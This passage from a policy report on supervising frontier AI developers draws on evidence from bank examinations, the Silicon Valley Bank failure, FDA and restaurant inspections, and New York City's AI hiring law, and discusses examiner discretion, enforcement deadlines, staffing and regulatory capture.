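Developers and examiners would have less time for anything the manual didn't list. If it named the four risks in the EU's code of practice, developers would probably build their best tests for those four, and examiners would spend most of their visit on the results. An unexpected dangerous ability might get little attention from either. The safety researchers who might otherwise have found it would often be the ones preparing for the examination. Paperwork would be especially likely to displace testing, because an examiner can check that a document exists in minutes, while a good test of whether a model helps someone make a weapon can take weeks.

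One remedy would be to reserve part of each examination, perhaps a fifth, for matters not on the published list. Examiners could use that time to work from the bottom up, as FDA investigators often did before QSIT. They might pick one strange transcript, ask who had seen it, and find out why nobody followed up.

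## How much depends on the individual examiner

Even with a long checklist, an FDA investigator has to decide whether a weak record deserves a finding, so two examiners can visit the same company and report different things. Researchers have measured such differences at banks, factories and restaurants, and their results partly support both the case for discretion and the case against it.

### The argument for discretion

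Suppose an examiner learns that an AI developer stopped a test of its model's hacking ability after two days. If a rule requires a test but does not specify its length, the developer has complied. An examiner with discretion can ask why the testers stopped, suggest a longer test, and press harder if the answer is poor. Wills considers this kind of proportionate response a main advantage of supervision. Officials would begin with informal guidance and could eventually delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Companies would also have a reason to be candid, because those that cooperate could expect lighter oversight.

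Wills also expects examiners to improve with experience. They would learn how developers work by reading internal documents, watching meetings and interviewing staff, and could pass good safety practices from one company to another. They could then change their questions as the technology changed, without waiting for a new regulation.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a similar position by comparing broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a required testing protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

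They list several assumptions behind their recommendation, including that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Both can be true, since someone who could not design a good biology test might still notice that a developer's test was too easy. But if officials cannot judge adequacy either, giving them discretion achieves little, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might then be preferable.

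### The rule-of-law objection

Under the rule of law, people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires, and officials should treat similar cases alike. Wills concedes that broad discretion conflicts with this ideal and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. A developer may not know how to comply until an examiner objects. An overzealous examiner could hold up a useful product, and one who depends on the industry for information may defer to it too much.

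Weak accountability makes these problems harder to correct. A bank that thinks its examiner is unusually harsh cannot easily compare its treatment with a rival's, because it cannot see the rival's findings.

Wills therefore says in a fuller paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that governments should use supervision only if it can achieve their goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last depends partly on how inconsistent examiners are in practice, which researchers can measure.

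### The same bank under two examiners

Since the mid-1990s, state banking departments have taken turns with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, in examining most healthy state-chartered banks in the United States. The examinations are usually 12 or 18 months apart, and the bank cannot choose whose turn it is. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

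Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall rating. The table shows who was responsible when the overall rating changed.

| Change in overall rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62 percent | 38 percent |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69 percent | 31 percent |
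| Downgrades of banks shared by the Federal Reserve and a state | 73 percent | 27 percent |
| Downgrades of banks shared by the FDIC and a state | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| All upgrades | 45 percent | 55 percent |

State examiners partly reversed federal examiners' downgrades. The average rating was about 0.07 points worse after a first federal examination, but only 0.02 points worse than at the start after the state examination that followed. These averages are small because most examinations left the rating unchanged. For a bank whose rating was in doubt, which agency examined it next mattered a good deal.

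Federal examiners were tougher on all six components, and the gap was widest for management. Two examiners looking at the same capital ratio have little to argue about, but they can easily disagree about whether a bank's managers are competent. Most questions about an AI developer's safeguards are closer to judging managers than to reading a capital ratio.

Agarwal and colleagues traced much of the gap to the agencies rather than to their employees. State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment had the largest effect of the factors tested. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

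The study offers some evidence that the federal examiners were more accurate as well as tougher. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and the banks whose state ratings were most lenient relative to their federal ones were more likely to fail later. But a weak economy can cause both leniency and failures, so leniency may not have caused all the extra failures. The study also covers mostly small banks. In 1996, those that the FDIC shared with the states had average assets of $95 million.

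Banks noticed the difference between examiners. They reported more bad loans and held more capital while a federal agency was in charge, and some began adjusting their accounts before the federal examiners arrived.

### What happened when the supervisors left

In September 1983 the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Savings and loans, or thrifts, mostly made home loans. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were small, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Most of those who stayed were clerks and junior assistants. Only two field supervisors were left to oversee almost 500 thrifts, and they divided the territory between them on a map.

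*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the federally chartered thrifts in those states with similar thrifts elsewhere that had to follow the same rules. By the end of 1985, the thrifts that had lost their supervisors had raised the share of their assets in risky real estate by about 7 percentage points more than the others had. The average thrift had capital worth only about 3.5 percent of its assets, so losing half the value of those extra investments would have wiped out its capital.

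The thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they used more accounting devices, such as deferring losses on assets they had sold. Without those devices, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to other thrifts. An official who checked only the reported ratio would have concluded that the thrifts were getting safer.

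Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision led to about 24 extra failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. The estimate is rough, because they calculated it from the average effect of each kind of risk. The increase in risk is better established, because commercial banks in the same states, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change. The oil industry can't explain the increase either, since thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took more risk than thrifts in neighboring Missouri.

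This episode is relevant to discretion because the thrift system divided the work between two groups. Examiners checked financial statements against the rules and could not ask for corrections or judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors could do both, and they were the ones who resigned. But the move also disrupted the examiners, and examinations fell by 28 percent, so the study cannot separate the effect of losing the supervisors' judgment from the effect of having fewer routine checks. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version, attributes the result to both.

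In early 1986 other regions agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week review of the thrifts. The rise in risky investment stopped when they arrived. The visitors knew these thrifts only from the records, which weakens the argument that examiners need years with a company to be useful. But they did know the industry, and an AI regulator could not borrow 250 people who already knew how to examine AI developers.

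### Extra attention for similar banks

Regulators rarely lose nearly all their supervisors at once, so a more common question is whether a company that already has examiners would be safer with more. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) answered it using the Federal Reserve's district boundaries, which date from the 1910s. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the bank holding companies in its own district. In 2014 the largest company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would therefore rank near the top in St. Louis but far lower in New York.

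Examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top five or so companies in a district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The companies that got more attention had a 15 to 25 percent lower share of nonperforming loans and steadier earnings. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more hours reduced the volatility of earnings by 9 to 10 percent, which lowered the chance of default about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

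These companies were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. This is evidence that closer supervision need not hold businesses back, at least for banks. The effect on risk was largest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

Hirtle and colleagues measured how much time examiners spent, but could not observe the quality of supervision or identify which of the examiners' actions made the difference. The top banks in a district may also have had advantages that the matching missed, such as weaker local competition. And the matching dropped the very largest banks, because they had no equivalent in another district. Those banks have the permanent teams of examiners that AI regulators would be most likely to copy.

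Each of these three bank studies had at least one author who worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works. The natural experiments make bias less likely, because the researchers did not decide which banks got more or stricter supervision.

### Factories and restaurants

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked seven years of FDA inspections of medical device plants to later recalls. Poor inspection results predicted recalls, but recalls were also more likely after the same investigator had returned to a plant repeatedly, which the paper attributes to complacency. Investigators were not assigned at random, so part of the pattern could have another cause, such as the FDA sending investigators back to plants they already knew were troubled.

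Familiarity with a company can both help and hinder an examiner. On her third visit, she knows where the records are and whom to ask, but she may also assume that a process she approved last time is still sound.

Even the time of day can affect what inspectors record. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied about 12,000 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in three US states. Inspectors cited fewer violations later in their working day, and fewer still when an inspection threatened to make them finish late. They cited more if the previous place was in poor condition. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would find 11 percent more violations if the effects of the daily schedule were removed and the effect of a bad previous kitchen were doubled. Nobody knew the true number of violations in each kitchen, but the condition of one restaurant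 should not affect the score of the next.

Discretion did better in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose where to go. The plants complied only slightly better. Officials found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves.

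The researchers used a statistical model of the regulator's choices to estimate that inspections of plants chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Officials might visit a plant they suspected of heavy pollution ten times in a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The estimate depends on the model as well as the trial. The researchers also concluded that officials knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring would have further improved their choices.

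### Two reviews of the same hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a comparison involving AI. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

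In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had looked at 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

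These were potential violations that no court had ruled on, and several could have involved the same company, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. Still, the difference is far larger than the gap between state and federal bank examiners. And this should have been one of the easier reviews, because much of the work was comparing a public document with a list of legal requirements, which is much easier than judging whether a frontier model is safe to release.

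The department already had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for deciding whether a company had violated the law, but its staff did not use it or consult the city's technology office. A written method cannot make reviewers consistent unless someone checks that they follow it.

The department also relied on complaints to find violators, and few complaints would have reached it. When the auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75 percent of the calls. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to train staff, write complaint procedures and, where appropriate, ask companies for interviews and demonstrations of their tools, which would bring its work closer to an examination.

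The department's leadership has changed too. Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, had been commissioner for about ten months when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from him across the department's work. The forecast doesn't depend on Levine alone, because the department also has more money and staff. But a company that judged its legal risk by the department's 2025 record could be badly wrong a year later.

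### When discretion helps

These results suggest that officials use discretion better when deciding where to look than when grading what they find. The Gujarat officials found the worst polluters more often than random selection would have, even with poor information. But bank examiners gave the same bank different ratings depending on who employed them, and restaurant inspectors cited different numbers of violations depending on the time of day. A sensible regime would let examiners follow their suspicions but give them common criteria for judging how serious a problem is.

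Examiners also need resources to use their discretion well. The state bank regulators with the fewest resources were among the most lenient, and thrifts took more risk when almost nobody was left to supervise them. Wills's argument depends on expertise building up over time, but an agency can lose it in a few weeks if experienced people leave.

Regulators have several ways to make examiners more consistent, and the evidence for them is uneven. The FDA data give some support for rotating investigators before familiarity makes them complacent. The bank data are less encouraging, because when examiners from two agencies take turns, the second can undo what the first did, and the bank can prepare for the stricter one. State and federal agencies both oversaw the banks in every period before they began alternating. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient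 after the change, although banks had less paperwork. This suggests that two agencies are stricter when they supervise a bank together than when they take turns.

The strongest test of pairing and peer review is a randomized trial of restaurant inspections that Daniel Ho ran with the health department in Seattle and King County (*Does Peer Review Work?*, 2017). For about four months, half the food inspectors visited some restaurants in pairs, scored them separately and then discussed their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60 percent of the time about identical conditions. When they later worked alone, they recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations than inspectors who had not been paired, and their scores appeared to vary less from one inspector to another.

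The Federal Reserve's internal debates over proposed findings are a weaker kind of peer review than King County's, where paired inspectors visited kitchens together. Colleagues in the Fed's debates mostly work from the examiner's memo, so they may not notice a problem that the examiner overlooked.

### A handful of AI developers

With so few US companies at the frontier, regulators could not use most of these methods to check their own examiners. Suppose one examiner records a serious finding in 40 percent of examinations and another in 20 percent, and that the companies they examine are equally safe. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each examiner needs roughly this many examinations:

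*n* = 7.84 × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

Two examiners would need to conduct 158 examinations in all for a regulator to discover that one was twice as strict as the other. If the regulator examined five developers twice a year, that would take almost 16 years. This estimate is optimistic, because repeated examinations of the same five companies are not independent.

Researchers could judge bank examiners by later bank failures and FDA investigators by later recalls, but AI catastrophes should be too rare for researchers to tell which AI examiners were lenient.

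The studies of banks are most useful here as warnings. Thrifts took more risk soon after their supervisors left, and AI developers under pressure from competitors might do the same. But the size of the effect could be quite different, because deposit insurance gave thrifts an unusual incentive to gamble by leaving the government to bear much of any loss. Staffing is a more immediate concern, since an office as new and small as New York's could lose most of its expertise if one or two people resigned.

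Bennett argues for dedicated teams that supervise each developer continuously, but such teams would be prone to the complacency that Ball and colleagues describe. Rotating examiners among so few companies would be awkward, because an examiner who moved from one developer to its closest rival would bring detailed knowledge of the first company's unreleased models. Regulators could instead rotate some members of each team at a time and impose strict rules on what they may disclose.

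Pairing examiners would work much better because it does not require many companies. A single developer has thousands of test transcripts and incident reports. A regulator could give two examiners the same 100 reports, have each decide separately which deserve a finding, and compare their answers within weeks. If they disagreed on 40, their supervisors could read those 40 to work out whether the criteria were vague or one examiner had missed something. Two examiners with the same training could still miss the same problems, so it would help if one came from another agency.

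## What happens after an examiner finds a problem

Once examiners issue a finding, the company has to correct the weakness. If it is slow to do so, officials must decide whether to take stronger action. Bank supervisors, the FDA and data protection authorities can take increasingly severe steps, but most findings never go past the mildest one.

### From a finding to a penalty

| | Banks | Device makers | Personal data in the EU |
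|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | Matter requiring attention (MRA), or MRIA if urgent | Form 483 | Advice |
| | Lower confidential rating | Classification of the inspection | Reprimand |
| | Informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding | Warning letter | Order to change or stop a practice |
| Most severe | Enforcement order, fine or loss of deposit insurance | Court decree | Fine |

A lower rating costs a bank money and restricts its decisions, even though the public never hears of it. Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation as a Federal Reserve governor and now teaches at Harvard, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that a badly rated bank pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. Regulators can also hold up its mergers.

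Regulators did not always have these intermediate penalties. In the nineteenth century the OCC could close a national bank that broke the law, but it had few milder remedies. It tolerated some violations because closing a bank could leave local businesses without credit. Congress did not give the agencies power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice until 1966.

After an inspection, the FDA decides whether the result calls for no action, voluntary action or official action. Only a small minority of inspections call for official action, which can lead to a warning letter. A decree has to come from a court, and getting one can take years. Philips agreed to one in April 2024, almost three years after its recall.

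A data protection authority can go straight to a fine at the end of an inquiry, but few cases reach that point. Ireland's authority had 352 supervision engagements with technology companies in 2025. Across all industries, it issued ten formal decisions that year, five of which included a fine or an order.

For banks, the Federal Reserve publishes the number of findings that were still open at the end of 2025:

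| Organizations | Number | Open findings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, under $10 billion in assets | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |
| US, $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| US, $100 billion or more, except the eight largest | 16 | 162 | 10.1 |
| Foreign, $100 billion or more in US assets | 17 | 174 | 10.2 |
| Eight largest US groups | 8 | 121 | 15.1 |

These 1,618 findings include both MRAs and MRIAs. The figures do not show how many led to a downgrade or an enforcement action, but most of the smaller banks kept satisfactory ratings, so most of their findings probably led to neither. The public can follow a large bank's findings from start to finish only in exceptional cases, the best documented of which involves a bank that failed.

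### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $211 billion, as customers deposited the money they had raised. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

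The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in long-term rates cut their value by roughly 6 percent. At the end of 2021 it held $98 billion of bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, and a one-point rise would cost it about $6 billion on those alone. Accounting rules let it leave such losses out of its reported capital unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 the bank reported about $15 billion in equity, but Tarullo cites an estimate that its equity at market prices was about minus $3 billion.

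Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the state of California rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 in every category except its access to cash, which they rated strong. During those years the bank repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, examiners saw weaknesses in how the bank managed that risk as early as 2020 but gave it only advice. They did not issue a finding on it until November 2022.

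The bank passed $100 billion in assets around the end of 2020, and a new team for large banks took over during 2021. That November, the team issued six findings on the bank's access to cash. It also considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. The team, together with senior colleagues and Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington, decided to postpone the rating until they had examined governance more closely, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before.

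In May 2022, that examination produced three urgent findings about the board of directors, risk management and internal audit. In July the bank failed its own test of whether it could survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The shortfall broke a binding regulation, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that it should have led to another urgent finding. Examiners instead accepted that the problem was merely "operational". The bank also made the test easier to pass by switching to less conservative assumptions.

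In August 2022 examiners downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017. The new rating created a presumption that they would seek an informal enforcement agreement, and they began drafting one. Officials in San Francisco, Washington and the state government all had to review the draft, and they also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. The draft cited in the 2023 review is dated March 10, 2023.

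On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on the morning of March 10, the day it closed. The FDIC later estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

### Thirty-one open findings

The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Of those 31, fifteen were more than a year old and twelve were "matters requiring immediate attention". One of the twelve, about fixing weaknesses in the bank's computer systems, had been open for 33 months.

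Thirteen of the open findings were about computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six were about access to cash, and only one was about interest rates. Examiners had found many problems at the bank but had written little about interest rate risk, one of the two risks that destroyed it. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, reports that the team had proposed a full review of interest rate risk. The team put governance and internal audit first and scheduled the interest rate review for May 2023.

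This happened more because of the examiners' priorities than because the Federal Reserve was unaware of the risk. In June 2022, other Federal Reserve staff warned that banks with many long-term bonds might have to sell them at a large loss if they needed cash. They identified SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrealized losses. In mid-February 2023, a presentation to the Board cited SVB as an example of a bank with significant risks. The inspector general found that the examiners had concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing risk and paid too little attention to its finances.

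The delays had several causes. Staff told the 2023 reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this. In 2021 examiners told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it.

It was also unclear who made the final decision. The San Francisco staff had formal authority over ratings but usually sought agreement from Board staff in Washington. The Board staff also graded San Francisco's work, and they graded its supervision of large banks as "strong" for 2022.

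Few supervisors were available at the crucial time. Scheduled supervision hours at the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The new team was not fully staffed until August 2022, more than a year after the handover.

### Rules, supervisors or culture

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) blame the bank's managers first, but also supervisors and weaker rules. Congress had raised the size threshold for stricter rules in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed its own requirements for banks of SVB's size. The reviewers calculated that under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to act on the shortfall. Its reported capital would also have been $1.9 billion lower.

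The capital figure is less persuasive than it looks because it covers only the bonds the bank was prepared to sell, while most of its losses were on bonds it planned to keep. The old capital rules would have revealed only about a tenth of the $18 billion gap between the bank's reported equity and its equity at market prices. The liquidity rule is a better argument, although the Federal Reserve conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank.

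Others rejected this part of the review. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases rather than the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own supervision. Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, had taken office in July 2022, so much of the criticism fell on his predecessors' policies.

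Almost everyone agreed that supervision had failed, but they disagreed about how. Federal Reserve staff said the supervisory culture had become too hesitant. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had become distracted from banks' safety and that their work now resembled "examination-as-management consulting". He thought tougher supervision would not help unless examiners concentrated on the main financial risks.

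The record supports both descriptions. The 13 findings on technology and the single finding on interest rates fit Newell's complaint. But the six findings on access to cash concerned the kind of risk he wanted examiners to look at. Officials still took nine months to lower the bank's rating, so better priorities alone would not have prevented the delay.

Tarullo doubts that different leaders would have prevented it either. Supervision of the three large banks that failed in 2023 was weak under appointees of both parties. In good times few voters or politicians want banks to lend less, so supervisors who object to risky lending have little support. In 2006 members of Congress from both parties attacked proposed guidance on commercial real estate loans. More than 500 banks later failed, many with heavy losses on such loans.

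Tarullo also warns against judging supervision only by its failures. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many banks survived because an examiner intervened, and decisions that look foolish after a collapse may have been reasonable at the time. SVB, however, changed the assumptions in its models instead of reducing its risks. Tarullo writes that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine," and the examiners' response to it is hard to defend.

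### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since adopted much of the banks' diagnosis. The Federal Reserve (2025) released new operating principles that November, which direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the change was "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it.

The April 2026 update described in the first section went further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), the update's standard for enforcement actions based on unsafe practices is an abnormally high probability of abnormal harm. If a bank discovers a problem itself, examiners should normally treat it as a non-binding observation. This rewards banks for looking for problems, but it also lets a serious problem escape a formal finding because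 the bank noticed it first.

The binding OCC and FDIC rule makes a similar change. The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal. Supporters complained that many findings had nothing to do with financial risk and that bank employees spent more and more time satisfying examiners. The American Action Forum (2026), which favored the rule, argued that informal findings often operate as "de facto mandates". Opponents replied that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might now neglect their controls to improve short-term results. The agencies answered that their experience did not support the link between procedures and financial risk, and that examiners could still act on poor procedures that threatened material harm.

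The agencies also say their standard would have let examiners act on SVB in time. They argue that a large rise in interest rates was "reasonably foreseeable" throughout 2022, so examiners could have issued an MRA to a bank that was vulnerable to one. This is plausible, and an MRA might have discouraged SVB from removing its protection against rising rates that year. But the agencies also warn examiners against "speculative concerns about future harm". In 2021, when interest rates were near zero and SVB was still buying long-term bonds, its managers could have called the danger speculative.

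A bank must correct an MRA, but under one provision, failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To issue an order on that ground, the agency has to show that the problem meets the stricter test for such a practice. This could make findings easier to ignore, although the agency can still lower the bank's rating in the meantime.

The rule, in force since November 2, does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve relies on principles that it can rewrite without public comment. In October 2025 it was planning to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent, according to a newspaper report that Tarullo cites.

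Examiners with sharper priorities could well have looked at SVB's bonds sooner, but a higher standard of proof could easily have delayed their response, because officials were already waiting for more evidence when the bank failed.

### Who may see a finding

Examiners' findings and ratings of a bank are confidential, mainly to encourage candor. Managers are more willing to hand over an embarrassing internal report if it will not appear in the newspapers. Publicity can also make a bank's problems worse. If SVB's depositors had read in late 2022 that examiners distrusted its interest rate models, many might have withdrawn their money that week.

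The drawback of keeping findings confidential is that hardly anyone outside can tell whether examiners are doing their job. SVB's depositors and investors could not see that it had 31 open findings. Its directors could, but the 2023 review found that they often treated the findings as a compliance exercise. Public embarrassment might have made them act faster.

The law requires an inspector general's review when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) also published more than two dozen documents that it would normally have kept secret. Even with this material, it is not clear who was responsible for the delays. As Tarullo points out, outsiders often cannot tell whether an examiner raised the right concern but was overruled by a superior.

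Regulators can be more open without naming banks. The Federal Reserve publishes totals, and the OCC released its internal manual on MRAs for the first time in August, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). These disclosures help banks understand what examiners want, but a depositor still cannot learn anything about a particular bank from them.

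The FDA is more open than bank supervisors are. It posts its inspection classifications and warning letters online, so a hospital can check a ventilator's maker before buying. Publicity is less dangerous for a device maker than for a bank because a device maker has no depositors who might start a run.

AI developers are closer to device makers than to banks in this respect, since they have no depositors who might all demand their money on the same day. But publishing the details of a weak safeguard could help attackers get around it. Officials could disclose that a finding exists, how serious it is and when the developer must correct it, and keep the technical details secret until the developer has done so.

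### Deadlines for dangerous capabilities

Suppose examiners find that a novice can easily get past the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The finding protects nobody until the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts the model. Silicon Valley Bank failed 16 months after examiners issued their findings on its access to cash, and the examiners still had no enforcement agreement with the bank. On the same timetable, examiners who issued the AI finding in January 2027 would still be drafting an agreement in May 2028. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

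After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress tried to prevent such delays by requiring regulators to take certain measures as a bank's capital fell below each of several set levels. This did not help with SVB, whose reported capital stayed well above the minimum. A similar rule would be even harder to write for AI, because there is no accepted measure of how dangerous a model is.

A law could require examiners to set a deadline for every serious finding, because a missed deadline is much easier to observe than a level of danger. A developer that had not shown by then that its safeguards worked would have to limit the model to vetted users until it did. A named official could extend the deadline, but would have to give written reasons. Silicon Valley Bank's case suggests that a deadline matters as much as a duty to act. The bank's 2022 downgrade created a presumption that officials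 would take enforcement action, but with no deadline, they kept drafting it for nearly seven months.

Automatic consequences may make examiners hesitate to record a finding that could take a product off the market, which would only move the delay to an earlier stage. They would also make mistaken findings more damaging. A temporary restriction that the developer can quickly appeal would reduce both problems, because examiners could act on incomplete evidence without doing permanent harm.

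The California and New York laws do not let an official order a developer to fix a dangerous weakness by a certain date. The European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict its model, so it could set such deadlines case by case. It would first have to learn of the weakness from its own staff or from someone else with access to the model.

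## Government examiners, outside assessors and embedded evaluators

Officials can set a deadline for fixing a dangerous weakness only after someone has found it. At a bank, that is usually a government examiner, but at an AI developer in late 2026 it may well be a private evaluator whom the developer invited in. The two could read the same records and report different things, because a developer can dismiss its evaluator and a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

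### How many examiners there are

The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Federal Reserve has a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the biggest banks. Teams of that size for just five AI developers would require 75 to 100 examiners, and the unit's staff have to test models as well as read documents.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Department of Commerce. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, so CAISI relies on developers' cooperation. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes building a regulator around CAISI's expertise, but estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress allows civil servants to earn.

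Nuclear plants get smaller teams than big banks do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, with offices on the site, and specialists join them for particular inspections. A reactor changes slowly enough for two people to get to know it well, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year.

Supporters of "dedicated continuous supervision" want AI developers to be supervised the way the largest banks are. Examiners would stay with one company long enough to learn its technology and its managers' habits. They would receive regular reports (large banks send their supervisors some reports every day), meet staff often and occasionally examine one subject in depth.

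The main argument for continuous supervision is that a company can prepare for a scheduled examination more easily than for questions it cannot predict. A developer could also start using a powerful new model internally a week after the examiners had left. Continuous supervision is expensive, but the small number of frontier developers makes it affordable. Supervisors could work mostly from their own offices, as British bank supervisors do, without a permanent desk at the company.

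Hirtle and colleagues found that extra supervisory hours made banks' earnings steadier, which gives the idea some support. But even 20 examiners cannot read everything a large company produces, so they depend on its employees to choose and summarize much of what they see. They may also come to trust those employees too much.

### Material and cultural capture

Regulatory capture means that officials serve the companies they oversee at the public's expense. In material capture, the motive is financial, such as the hope of a well-paid job at the company. In cultural capture, officials who spend years among a company's staff come to share the staff's assumptions and may treat the company leniently without expecting anything in return.

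The evidence on material capture is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. In banking, however, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more regulators moved to and from the private sector when enforcement was strict. This is more consistent with banks hiring people who understand demanding rules than with banks rewarding leniency. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that state bank examiners were lenient in the hope of a job.

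Frontier AI could be worse than either, because the pay gap is so large and so few companies need an examiner's skills. An examiner who annoys one developer may lose a fifth of her possible future employers.

Cultural capture is harder to measure, and much of the evidence comes from interviews. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong with its supervision. Employees told him that colleagues deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The FDA investigators who became less effective after repeated visits to the same plant may have had a milder form of capture, although boredom could also explain the decline.

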